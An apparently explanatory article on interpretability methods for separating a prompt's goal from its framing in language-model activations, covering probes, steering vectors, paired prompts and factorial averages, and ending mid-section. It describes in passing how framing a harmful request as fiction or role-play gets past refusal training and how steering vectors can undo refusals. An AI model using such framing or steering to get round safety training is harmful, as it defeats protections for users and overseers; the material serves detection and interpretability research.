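# Separating semantic factors such as goal and framing in language model activations: methods and limits

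## What does it mean to separate goal from framing inside a language model?

The goal of a prompt is the task or information the user requests, and its framing is how the user presents that request. The same goal can be written as a plain instruction or as part of a story. Goal and framing are semantic factors, which are aspects of a text's meaning that can vary while other aspects stay the same. Both affect the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. Disentanglement is the attempt to split those activations into parts that each represent only one factor.

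Two harmless goals and two framings give four prompts, each followed by the text of the same rental contract:

| | Plain request | Scene in a story |
|---|---|---|
| **Summarise** | Summarise this contract. | Write a scene in which a lawyer reads this contract and summarises it for a client. |
| **Translate** | Translate this contract into French. | Write a scene in which a lawyer reads this contract and translates it into French for a client. |

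Suppose a grid of prompts has one goal per row and one framing per column. A perfect separation would turn each prompt into two lists of numbers, one that changes only with the goal and one that changes only with the framing.

Much of the interest in separating goal from framing comes from safety research. Companies train chat models to refuse certain requests, but an attacker can sometimes get past the refusal by presenting the same request as part of a film script or role-play. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) call this a goal-preserving framing attack. The prompts are fluent and contain no strange strings for a filter to catch, so Farzam and colleagues examine the model's activations instead. Their detector uses the framing part of the activations rather than the goal part, and flags prompts whose framing part is unusual compared with those of ordinary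 prompts.

Another reason to separate goal from framing is to control a model's output. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, give the example of making the output more persuasive while preserving its content. In the contract case, an edit that makes the answer more story-like should not also turn a summary into a translation. There is also a scientific reason. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that people design a model's training procedure but do not specify what the model learns from it. A clean split would help to show where in the network a representation of the task forms and whether the framing changes the computation.

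### Activations in a frozen model

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward network transforms the result, and the layer adds its output to the vector it received. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

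An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries. Researchers often take the activation at the last token of the prompt, because that is the only position where attention can draw on the whole prompt.

A language model computes new activations for every prompt, while its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same. Freezing a model means leaving its weights unchanged while studying its activations. Any tool for separating factors is then outside the model and takes activations as input, so the findings describe the model that people actually use. Retraining a model to keep goal and framing apart may well be possible, but it would not show whether the original model keeps them apart.

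There is little reason to expect training to separate these factors. A language model first learns by predicting the next token, which depends on all of them at once. If a prompt asks for a story that includes a summary of the contract, a good first word depends on the task, the fictional setting, the language and the contents of the contract. One vector has to hold all of this information, and nothing in training reserves any particular entries for the goal. Single entries often respond to several unrelated concepts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation as a point that lies at varying distances along thousands of directions at once.

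### Probes, steering vectors and the linear representation hypothesis

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a factor from activations. A linear probe for framing computes w·h + b, where h is the activation and w and b are learned, and predicts "story" if the result is positive. In a typical case described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Bürger and colleagues ran true and false statements through small models and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. In Llama-3-8B, the classifier predicted truth best from the middle layers' activations.

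A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output in a chosen way. They often compute it by averaging the activations for each of two groups of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Karlekar and colleagues explain that if one group contains harmful prompts and the other harmless ones, shifting activations along the resulting direction can make a model answer requests it would have refused, or refuse requests it would have answered.

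Behind both tools stands the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that activations are a linear function of the underlying concepts, so that each concept has a direction. Writing h(goal, framing) for the activation, the hypothesis makes a prediction about the four prompts:

h(summarise, story) − h(summarise, plain) ≈ h(translate, story) − h(translate, plain)

If a model represents goal and framing separately, turning a plain request into a story should change its activations by the same vector whatever the task. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the classic single-word example, in which "men" minus "women" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". But Karlekar and colleagues note that a direction learned in one context often stops working in another, and they distinguish two causes. The direction may have captured something that only correlated with the concept in the first context,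 which better data could fix. Or the model may encode the concept differently in the two contexts, in which case no single direction represents it in both.

"Linear" also covers several claims that are easy to confuse. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, consider rewriting every activation h in new coordinates as Mh, where M is an invertible matrix. A steering vector v becomes Mv, but a probe w must become the inverse transpose of M times w to keep its readings the same. Probes and steering vectors are therefore different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. The angles between directions can also change. Suppose the goal direction is (1, 0), the framing direction is (0, 1), and M sends (x, y) to (x + y, y). The directions become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart instead of 90, yet a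 linear probe can read exactly what it could before. Calling two directions orthogonal therefore assumes that one set of coordinates is the right one.

### Framing theory

The idea that presentation can vary while content stays fixed comes from psychology. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the safe programme would save 200 people, and 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. Another group read that 400 people would die under the same programme, and only 22% chose it.

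The example most often repeated, 90% survival against 10% mortality, has a medical source. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), writing with Tversky in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read that 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the operation and its aftermath, others that 10 die. Radiation kills nobody during treatment but leaves fewer people alive after five years. According to Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, 18% chose radiation under the survival wording and 44% under the mortality wording, and experienced physicians were no less susceptible than clinic patients. (Farzam and colleagues credit these numbers to the 1981 article, which has the disease problem instead.)

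The 1986 article also explains that wording could not affect people's choices if they first converted every version of a problem into one standard form, a "canonical representation". The goal part of a disentangled activation would similarly represent a request the same way however the prompt phrases it.

Political scientists broadened the idea of framing. Chong and Druckman's 2007 review of framing theory, which Farzam and colleagues build on, divides a message into a proposition that stays the same and a presentation that can vary. Equivalency frames state the same facts in logically equivalent words, for example by giving a survival rate instead of a mortality rate. Emphasis frames keep the proposition but draw attention to different considerations, as when one speaker discussing a new road talks about jobs and another talks about noise.

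Farzam and colleagues turn the emphasis version into a formula for prompts. They suppose that the model complies when ω(F)·(r − b) exceeds a threshold and refuses otherwise. Here r lists the rewards of doing the task on several considerations, b lists the penalties, and ω(F) lists the weight that the framing F gives each consideration. Suppose r − b = (2, −3) and the threshold is zero. With equal weights of (1, 1), the result is −1 and the model refuses. If the prompt adds a story that halves the second weight, the result is 0.5 and the model complies, although the task has not changed. The formula is based on an analogy with human attitudes, and Farzam and colleagues assume the weights rather than measure them.

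The analogy is imperfect because nobody can use arithmetic to check that a plain request and a story prompt are equivalent, as one can with 90 survivors and 10 deaths out of 100 people. A scene with a lawyer in it is a different piece of writing from a bare summary, so a strict reader could say that the story prompt has a different goal. Whoever writes the prompts partly decides where the goal ends and the framing begins.

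### A formal model and three demands

Farzam and colleagues write a prompt as X = S(A, B), where A and B are the two factors and S is whatever process turns them into text. The frozen model maps the prompt to an activation φ(X) at a chosen layer. A decomposer D then maps the activation to a pair of vectors, (v_A, v_B) = D(φ(X)), with v_A meant for the goal and v_B for the framing. The formula assumes that the two factors determine the whole prompt, but they rarely do, since two people asked to put a summary into a story will write different scenes. Farzam and colleagues call the extension to further variables straightforward. The formula is easy to extend, but the leftover variation can end up in either vector.

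A good separation could mean any of three things:

- v_A contains all of A. In the notation of information theory I(A; v_A) = H(A), which means that knowing v_A removes all uncertainty about the goal.
- v_A contains nothing else. For someone who already knows the goal, v_A gives no further information about the framing: I(v_A; B | A) = 0.
- v_A and v_B are geometrically orthogonal, so that their inner product is zero.

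None of these implies another. Let g be 1 for summarise and 2 for translate, and let f be 1 for plain and 2 for story. Three imaginary decomposers then behave as follows:

| v_A | v_B | All of the goal in v_A? | Nothing else in v_A? | Orthogonal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (g, f, 0, 0) | (0, 0, g, f) | yes | no | yes |
| (g, 0) | (f, 0) | yes | yes | no |
| (0, 0) | (f, 0) | no | yes | yes |

A decomposer might output two vectors, one meant to encode the goal g and the other the framing f. If the vectors are (g, f, 0, 0) and (0, 0, g, f), it has separated nothing, because each vector reveals both factors. A test that measures only the angle between the vectors would still pass it, because they are orthogonal. The same test would fail (g, 0) and (f, 0), which separate the factors perfectly but are not orthogonal.

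The confusion matters in practice because "leakage" is used in two senses. It usually means that the part meant for one factor contains information about another, which violates the requirement that v_A contain nothing else. Farzam and colleagues instead measure leakage by the average squared inner product of v_A and v_B, which concerns orthogonality. They also reject complete statistical independence of the two vectors as a target, because not every goal can go with every framing in a coherent prompt. This is a fair objection, since if few people ask for translations inside stories, even a vector that held only the goal would help predict the framing. But the requirement on v_A already allows for this, because it concerns only what v_A adds about the framing once the goal is known.

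### Why a successful probe is not enough

If a probe reads the framing from activations without error, the activations contain that information. This is a weak result, because the framing is already in the prompt, and a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property that is computable from the input, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in its summary of the probing literature. Restricting the probe to be linear does not help when there are few data points. Four points in a 4,096-dimensional space almost never lie in a common plane, and when they do not, a linear probe can fit all sixteen ways of assigning them two labels, including random ones. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that later layers may be unable to use information that an outside classifier can decode.

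Identifiability is a stronger property. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the idea that a unique model fits the data. Informally, two factors are identifiable if enough data of a given kind determine what the factors are, apart from harmless differences such as the names of the values or the scale of the numbers. The formal theorems specify what data are needed and which differences count as harmless.

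A probe can be perfectly accurate even when goal and framing are not separately identifiable from the data. If a data set of contract prompts contained only plain requests for summaries and stories with translations, half of the table would be missing. The same probe could then predict both the goal and the framing with 100% accuracy, and adding more prompts of these two kinds would not show which one it detects.

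Goal and framing can be closely correlated in real data sets. In one experiment by Karlekar and colleagues, a probe was trained to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, some direct and others framed as role-play or hypotheticals. Style largely predicted the label in the training data, so a direction could score well by encoding style alone. In the test data, that correlation was weaker, absent or reversed. Across the study's tasks, ordinary probes measured the target concept less accurately under such shifts than a method that used style labels to learn a shared direction plus a correction for each style.

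Filling in the missing half of the table removes the correlation between goal and framing, but other correlations can remain. Here, both story prompts are longer than both plain ones, so a vector that encodes only length would look like a framing vector on all four prompts. Ruling this out requires a long plain request or a very short story.

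## How are prompts paired so that one factor changes and the other stays fixed?

The four contract prompts form six pairs. Two pairs share a goal but differ in framing: the plain and story requests for a summary, and the plain and story requests for a translation. Two share a framing but differ in goal: the two plain requests, and the two story requests. The last two, such as the plain summary and the story translation, differ in both, and Farzam and colleagues do not use such pairs.

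Writing A_i for the goal of prompt i and B_i for its framing, they define the two sets of pairs as

- P_A = {(i, j): A_i = A_j and B_i ≠ B_j}, the same-goal pairs
- P_B = {(i, j): B_i = B_j and A_i ≠ A_j}, the same-framing pairs

Each pair has a label for its set. The label shows that two prompts have the same goal without showing what that goal is, so a method that learns from the pairs doesn't need a list of goals or framings. Whoever builds the pairs still needs to know the goal and framing of each prompt.

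If the linear representation hypothesis holds, and two prompts share a goal but differ in framing, subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's cancels the goal. The result reflects the framing and any other differences between the two texts. Those other differences cause most of the difficulty in building pairs.

### GoalFrameBench

Farzam and colleagues built a collection of prompts called GoalFrameBench to train their method. They started from published safety test sets, taking harmful prompts from a collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusal training) and harmless ones from JailbreakBench and related benchmarks.

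GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then rewrote each starting prompt in two ways, producing up to ten versions of each kind. It either kept the framing and worked in a new goal, or kept the goal and invented a new scene. Harmful and harmless starting prompts, each rewritten in both ways, make four groups, which Farzam and colleagues call quadrants. Before training, they cut all four groups to the size of the smallest.

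The rewriting produced 5,286 prompts, including the starting ones. Farzam and colleagues then added each goal as a bare one-line request, which they called a "null framing", bringing the total to 6,269. They obtained 86,824 same-goal pairs and 89,419 same-framing pairs from these prompts.

Pairs far outnumber prompts because one goal with 11 framings gives 55 pairs. The average prompt appears in about 56 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent evidence, and one badly rewritten prompt spoils dozens of them.

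The count of same-framing pairs is also lower than the definition implies. The null framing accounts for 983 prompts, which should form more than 480,000 same-framing pairs if their goals all differ. That is over five times the reported total, so Farzam and colleagues must have left out most of these pairs or not treated the null framing as a shared framing. Outsiders cannot check which, because the preprint came out without the full corpus.

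GPT-4.1 also refused some of the rewrites, and Farzam and colleagues allowed it three attempts per prompt. Any combinations it refused all three times are missing from the data, and these are unlikely to be random.

### How many prompts does it take to see every value?

A builder who writes the prompts can make sure that every goal and every framing appears. Someone who samples prompts at random, for example from a log of real requests, has to collect enough of them. Farzam and colleagues prove that it is enough to have

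n ≥ (1/p_min) · log(size/δ)

where p_min is the probability of the rarest value of either factor, "size" is the number of values of whichever factor has more, log is the natural logarithm, and δ is the accepted risk of missing a value of one factor.

A value with probability p is absent from n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np). Summing this over all values of a factor gives at most size · e^(−n·p_min). Setting this upper limit equal to δ and solving for n gives the bound.

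With 100 equally likely goals, 100 equally likely framings and δ = 0.05, p_min is 0.01 and the bound is 100 · log(2,000) ≈ 760.1, or 761 prompts. Each factor then has at most a 5% chance of a missing value, so all 200 values appear with a probability of at least 90%. If the rarest framing instead occurred once in 10,000 prompts, the bound would rise to about 76,000.

The bound applies to seeing every goal and every framing, not every combination of the two. With 100 goals and 100 framings there are 10,000 combinations, and 761 prompts can include at most 7.6% of them. By the same reasoning, it takes about 115,000 random prompts to be 90% sure of seeing every combination.

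Farzam and colleagues acknowledge that the bound also does not guarantee pairs. A goal that appears only once cannot be part of a same-goal pair. With 761 prompts, on average, 0.8 of the 200 values still appear fewer than twice, and it takes about 1,000 prompts to be 90% sure that every value appears at least twice.

### What the pairs determine

Farzam and colleagues justify learning from pairs with their Proposition 4.1, which assumes that both factors have finitely many values and that every value appears in at least one pair of the matching set. Under these assumptions, the pairs are a sufficient statistic for how often each value occurs, meaning that they retain all the information in the data about those frequencies.

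In the proof, each prompt is a dot, and a line joins every two prompts that have the same goal. Prompts with the same goal form one connected cluster, and no line joins two clusters, so the size of a cluster is the number of prompts with that goal. The contract example has two clusters of two dots each. The lines do not show which cluster contains the summaries, so they give the number of prompts in each group without identifying the group's goal.

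This result is much weaker than it may sound because the argument doesn't involve the language model. Replacing every activation with random numbers would leave the pairs, clusters and counts unchanged, even though the activations would no longer contain any factors to separate. In GoalFrameBench, the counts mostly reflect how many rewrites Farzam and colleagues requested, which they already knew. Whether pairs determine a representation of the goal is a separate question that requires assumptions about how activations depend on the factors.

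### Pairs from other sources

Templates give the cleanest pairs. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) used a language model to generate 100 subjects for each concept, then put each subject in two sentences that differ only in their last word, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Changing one word works for a property that one word can express, but a story framing takes many words.

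Pairs of whole prompts are harder to control. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request for a text to a friend about the quarter. The two prompts are meant to differ in formality, but the medium and the reader also change. The paper's truthfulness pair contrasts an accurate summary with invented details, which arguably changes the goal.

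People can also edit existing texts by hand. Annotators edited restaurant reviews for the CEBaB benchmark, changing, for example, whether a review praises the ambience. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object in *LIBERTy* that such edits are costly, that the reviews are short and simple, and that an annotator's edit only approximates how the text would have read if the concept had been different.

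Toker and colleagues generate pairs from a causal model in which, for example, a job applicant's gender affects education and work experience. GPT-4o writes a personal statement from a list of such attributes, a persona and a template. To make the second member of the pair, they change one attribute, update the others that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the statement again with the same persona and template.

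Toker and colleagues used these pairs to test methods that predict how a classifier's output would respond to a change in one concept. One method has a language model edit the text, and its average error was 0.55, where 0 is perfect. Another picks the most similar existing text that already has the desired value of the concept. Its average error was 0.34 when it used an encoder trained on the task to measure similarity. Earlier work on CEBaB had found that model edits did better than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because the model edits resemble the human edits that served as the standard there.

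The two approaches differ over what counts as part of a factor. A story normally has characters and dialogue, and is longer than a plain request. A pair should let length change if the researcher treats the extra length as part of the story framing, and hold it fixed if the researcher treats length as a separate factor. Both choices are acceptable, but they define different framing factors.

Pairs are easy to collect from natural text. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) suggest, for example, pairing sentences from Wikipedia articles. The two sentences differ in several unknown ways, but not in every way. In one of the paper's examples, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame", which changes three properties and keeps the shape and the object.

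For each factor, the prompt pairs that keep it fixed must include changes to every other factor. This condition fails if every change to a story also makes it longer, because no pair then changes the framing while keeping the length fixed. Learning from these pairs also requires a method that identifies which factors changed.

Researchers can also match activations instead of texts. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) collected activations for each response token from two separate data sets, such as medical questions and general instructions. For every activation from one set, they found the nearest one from the other by cosine distance and subtracted it. They searched within small batches to stop a few activations from dominating, and allowed several activations to share a partner. Because an activation reflects both the token and its context, they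 expect the subtraction to isolate the difference in context.

This method requires no writing, but it doesn't guarantee that matched activations share the intended factor. The nearest partner depends on whatever varies most in the activations. If length dominates, the method may match a story about a summary with some other long text, whatever its goal. The measure of similarity also matters. Toker and colleagues found that matching error rose from 0.34 to 0.49 when they replaced the task-trained encoder with general-purpose sentence embeddings (vectors meant to summarise a sentence's meaning).

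### What else changes when a model rewrites a prompt

Changing a prompt's framing means rewriting most of the prompt. Language models are the cheapest way to do this thousands of times, but they also make changes that nobody requested. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories under three instructions, producing 2,700 rewrites. All 13 of his style measures shifted, each in the same direction for all three models. Words became longer, vocabulary became more varied, and first-person pronouns became rarer. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the shift by only 32%.

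An original prompt and a model's rewrite of it differ in authorship as well as in the intended factor. GoalFrameBench contains such pairs because it combines the starting prompts and bare goals with rewrites by GPT-4.1.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to cancel some of these changes. It studies reward models, which score other models' answers, and uses GPT-4o to rewrite texts. One film review full of typos began with a vowel and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Anyone comparing only these two texts would wrongly attribute the two-point rise to the first letter.

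Reber and colleagues address this by rewriting the text twice. In the second rewrite, GPT-4o changed the opening back to a vowel but left the typos corrected, and the score was again −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, which is zero. Reber and colleagues repeated the test on many reviews, adding more and more typos to those that began with a vowel. Estimates from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong, while those from two rewrites stayed near zero.

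The method assumes that unrequested changes are equally likely in both directions, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the intended change. Corrected typos fit the first assumption, but changes in length often don't, because turning a plain request into a story adds words and turning it back removes them, so the two rewrites still differ in length. For activations, the second assumption is close to the linear representation hypothesis and may fail for the same reasons.

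Topic can do even more damage than style. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compared, on ten concepts, a balanced set of examples with one in which about 90% came from a single cluster of topics. The score of a steering vector computed from averages fell from 0.565 on the balanced set to 0.306 on the skewed one. The vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction (1 would mean they point the same way). Removing the topic direction, using topic labels, raised the score to 0.583. This repair requires identifying the unwanted factor and labelling it.

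### Does the fixed factor stay fixed?

When a model makes a small edit to a text, human reviewers mostly find that the rest of the meaning survives. For *UNMASK* (2026), a reviewer checked 100 edits that had passed a model's quality filter. Each edit was meant to remove one feature of a text without changing its correct label. The label survived in 94 cases and the feature was gone in 98. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a human review of 60 paraphrases, mostly of a few dozen words, rated 56 as equivalent to the original and 4 as slightly different. For *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), which edited the reasoning of whole papers, annotators judged a slightly lower share of the edits correct, at 88%.

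Broader rewriting is less reliable. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, changed one qualifier in each of 80 passages and had a model reword everything except the changed sentence, with instructions to keep every other claim and qualification. In a review of 24 of the rewrites, 20 showed a possible shift in meaning beyond the deliberate one. Of all 80 rewrites, 16 also missed the requested length by more than 15%. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that models significantly altered the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct grammar.

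Van Nuenen reports average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between the sentence embeddings of stories and their rewrites, against 0.22 for random pairs of texts, and concludes that the rewrites mainly changed form. This seems to conflict with the results above, but a high average similarity is compatible with many small changes of meaning. It shows that a rewrite is still about the same events, whereas a same-goal pair must also keep the goal the same.

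Another model can be used to discard bad pairs, but model judges tend to be generous and do not always agree. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), two judges accepted an average of 94.8% of paraphrases as preserving the meaning, and their rates differed by 5.6 percentage points. Kaliutau tested judges on changes they should have rejected. When only the qualifier differed from the original, four judges wrongly approved between 0% and 45% of the passages. When the surrounding text was also new, their wrong approval rates rose by 23 to 60 percentage points. One judge approved a passage in which "often" had been changed to "always", calling the change minor.

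This is a problem for same-goal pairs, in which almost all of the surrounding text is new. Giving the judges a short checklist for comparing claims, qualifications and frequencies cut wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. Kaliutau did not test how often the checklist leads judges to reject good paraphrases.

Farzam and colleagues' published examples include pairs of both kinds in which the factor meant to stay fixed drifts. In one same-goal pair, the shared goal is advice on protecting creative work from piracy. One prompt is a request for an account of a film character's precautions, and the other is a request for a forum post addressed to fellow creators. The subject is the same, but the user would receive a different kind of text from each.

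In a same-framing pair, both prompts come from a novelist who wants a realistic chapter. One novel is a workplace drama with a scene about getting home safely after drinks, and the other is a psychological thriller about a cult. The genre and mood change along with the goal. The "same framing" label is therefore correct only if the framing is just "a novelist wants realism". If framing also includes genre, a method trained on such pairs will learn to leave genre out of the part that represents framing.

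### Goals and framings that do not combine

Some drift is hard to avoid because a goal may not fit the framing it is supposed to share. Farzam and colleagues acknowledge that many combinations produce incoherent or implausible prompts. For example, a lawyer in a story can plausibly translate one page of a contract for a client. If the contract has sixty pages, the result is either an ordinary translation with a line of fiction at the top, which loses the framing, or a scene that skips most of the text, which loses the goal.

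Some goals and framings combine awkwardly. Leaving those combinations out of the table of prompts affects any estimate that averages over its rows and columns. If they are kept, a rewriter trying to make them read sensibly may change the factor it should hold fixed, for example by turning a workplace drama into a thriller. It is safer to choose a smaller set of goals and framings that all combine naturally, such as everyday tasks and short documents, and to write a prompt for every combination. The results then apply only to prompts of that kind, and not to the strained and unusual combinations that matter most for detecting jailbreaks.

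## Can averages of activations separate two factors?

Difference-in-means, the usual method for computing a steering vector, also gives a goal vector. It subtracts the average activation for one goal from the average for the other. Details that vary between prompts regardless of the goal, such as the names in the contracts, average out, but anything that differs systematically between the two groups stays in the vector.

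Framing often differs in this way. Suppose 80% of the summary prompts are plain requests and the rest are stories, while only 20% of the translation prompts are plain. Let c be the activation for a translation in a story, g the change when a summary replaces the translation, and f the change when a plain request replaces the story. If the two changes simply add, then

- average for summaries = c + g + 0.8f
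- average for translations = c + 0.2f

Subtracting gives g + 0.6f instead of g. With g = (2, 0) and f = (1, 3), the estimated goal vector is (2, 0) + 0.6 · (1, 3) = (2.6, 1.8), about 35 degrees away from the true one. Adding this vector to turn a translation into a summary would also move the activation 60% of the way from a story to a plain request. Using more prompts in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

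The estimated framing vector is also wrong. If both goals have equally many prompts, 80% of the plain prompts and 20% of the story prompts are summaries, so the estimate is f + 0.6g = (2.2, 3). The true vectors are 72 degrees apart, but the estimated ones are only 19 degrees apart. A researcher might conclude that the model barely distinguishes goal from framing, when the small angle is due to the imbalance in the data set.

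A balanced design removes the error. If half the prompts for each goal are plain, both averages contain 0.5f, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves (2, 0). Any share of plain prompts works if it is the same for both goals and the effects add.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes a nearly total confound. A small Llama model correctly answered that "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", but it also answered that if Alice is married to Bob, Alice is married to Alice. Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the model's average activation on failures from its average on successes. Success on the contradictions coincided almost perfectly with answering "contradiction", so the resulting vector mostly encoded that answer. Applying the vector only to the kinds of question the model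 got wrong raised accuracy to 100%. On questions the model already handled well, the vector lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" there too. Using the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation) instead of the difference in means gave 44.2% on those questions, so the problem came more from the examples than from the averaging.

Some methods try to repair the vector without balancing the data. The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* keeps only directions along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts. On the topic-skewed data described earlier, it scored 0.543 without topic labels, almost matching the score from using labels to remove the topic direction. The method relies on the unwanted variation also appearing in the other concepts' examples. If stories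 occurred with only one goal, variation in framing would look specific to that goal, and the method would tend to keep it.

### Four averages instead of two

A two-by-two design provides four averages, one for each combination of goal and framing. Let a be 1 for summaries and −1 for translations, and let b be 1 for plain requests and −1 for stories. Each average activation is then

h(a, b) = m + aA + bB + abI

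where m is the overall mean, A the goal effect, B the framing effect and I the interaction, which depends on the combination. Call the four averages SP (summary, plain), SS (summary, story), TP (translation, plain) and TS (translation, story). Adding all four cancels A, B and I, because each appears twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign. Adding the two summary averages and subtracting the two translation averages leaves 4A, and the other terms follow in the same way:

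- m = (SP + SS + TP + TS)/4
- A = (SP + SS − TP − TS)/4
- B = (SP − SS + TP − TS)/4
- I = (SP − SS − TP + TS)/4

Since a changes from −1 to 1 between the goals, the full goal difference is 2A. Likewise, the full framing difference is 2B. The formula fits any four averages exactly. The linear representation hypothesis is the further claim that I is close to zero.

The following averages violate that claim:

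| | Plain | Story |
|---|---|---|
| **Summarise** | (3, 4) | (2, −1) |
| **Translate** | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |

Here m = (1.5, 1.5), A = (1, 0), B = (0.5, 1.5) and I = (0, 1). The goal difference is still (2, 0) and the framing difference is still (1, 3), but the goal difference is (2, 2) among plain requests and (2, −2) among stories. These last two vectors are perpendicular, and their balanced average, (2, 0), is 45 degrees from each.

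Balancing therefore removes confounding but not interaction. When goal and framing interact, the estimated goal difference also depends on the share of prompts with each framing. If 80% of the prompts for each goal were plain, the estimate would be (2, 1.2), even though framing and goal would be uncorrelated.

The interaction belongs to neither factor. One sign of this is that the "goal effect" depends on the convention used to define it. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) measures each effect from a baseline condition and defines the interaction as the difference between the combined result and the sum of the separate effects. If the translation in a story is the baseline, the goal effect in the table is (2, −2), the framing effect is (1, 1) and the interaction is (0, 4). The four averages are the same as before, and no experiment could show which goal effect is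 the real one.

A decomposer with one output for the goal and one for the framing has no separate output for the interaction, abI. If abI goes into the goal part, anyone who knows the goal can read the framing from the sign of abI, which is leakage. Putting abI in the framing part leaks the goal in the same way. Leaving it out avoids this leakage but discards information that the model may use.

### A missing combination

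Suppose the translations in stories are missing, perhaps because the model that wrote the prompts refused to produce them. Three averages remain for four unknown vectors. For any vector t, the replacements

m + t, A − t, B − t, I + t

leave the three observed averages unchanged. In SP, for example, t appears twice with each sign and cancels. Only the missing average changes, by 4t. More prompts for the three observed combinations cannot help, because every choice of t fits them equally well.

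Researchers usually get an answer by assuming that I is zero. In the example, this gives a goal difference of (2, 2), which is correct for plain requests but wrong for stories. It also predicts (0, −3) for the missing average instead of (0, 1). Researchers could not detect the mistake from the remaining data.

A missing combination is less of a problem in a larger grid. Ten goals and ten framings give 100 averages, enough to estimate the overall mean, nine goal effects, nine framing effects and 81 interactions. If one combination is missing, the other 99 averages can still show whether the effects generally add, but not whether the missing combination is an exception.

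*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) uses a complete grid of prompts and words to find a direction linked to refusal. Prompt effects and word effects each sum to zero on a balanced grid, so averaging over all the cells leaves only the shift that the cells share. The paper then tests this shift on prompts and words outside the fitting data. With the separate prompt and word effects removed, the distance a cell's activations move along the shared direction predicts the change in refusal with a rank correlation of 0.65.

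### How large are interactions?

The size of the interaction depends on what the model has to do with the two factors. Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, applied the two-by-two formula to three small models reading statements such as "Lina is red and Niko is blue", with the two colours as the factors. At middle depth, the interaction accounted for 49% to 82% of the combined squared length of A, B and I. In sentences that varied grammatical number instead, its share stayed below 10% at every depth Shu sampled. (In the contract example above it is 22%.)

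With the colours, the effect of changing one tended to reverse when the other changed. In the contract example, the two versions of the goal difference are 2(A + I) and 2(A − I), where A is the main effect and I is the interaction. Their inner product is 4(|A|² − |I|²), which is negative when the interaction is longer than the main effect. This happened for the colours at middle depth in all three models, so a single averaged colour direction would have missed most of what the models represented about the colours.

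A task can also depend mainly on an interaction. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, had models supply the missing month in sentences stating, for example, that the time between January and March equals the time between May and the missing month. They varied the three given months independently and split the activations into an overall mean, three single-month effects, three pairwise interactions and a three-way interaction. On a complete, balanced grid, the gap between the first two months can appear only in interactions, because neither month determines it alone.

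In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the interaction between the first two months sharply reduced accuracy around layers 15 to 17. From about layer 18, removing the three-way interaction had the same effect. The other two pairwise interactions were just as neatly organised by the gaps between months, but removing them barely changed accuracy. Keeping only the overall mean and the three-way interaction in the later layers gave better accuracy than the unmodified model, even though this discarded the individual effect of each month.

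The number of prompts needed for such a decomposition multiplies with each factor. Varying three months requires 12³ = 1,728 prompts for each version of the sentence, and varying a fourth would require 20,736.

Arora and colleagues chose a task whose answer depends on a combination of factors, so a large interaction is unsurprising. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) tested tone and emotion, which are closer to framing, in OpenLLaMA-3B. The texts covered all four combinations of formal or informal tone and emotional or neutral content. Claflin first trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a few active units. A second network then predicted the remaining error using both sums and products of those units. A final autoencoder split the second network's internal values into 7,500 features.

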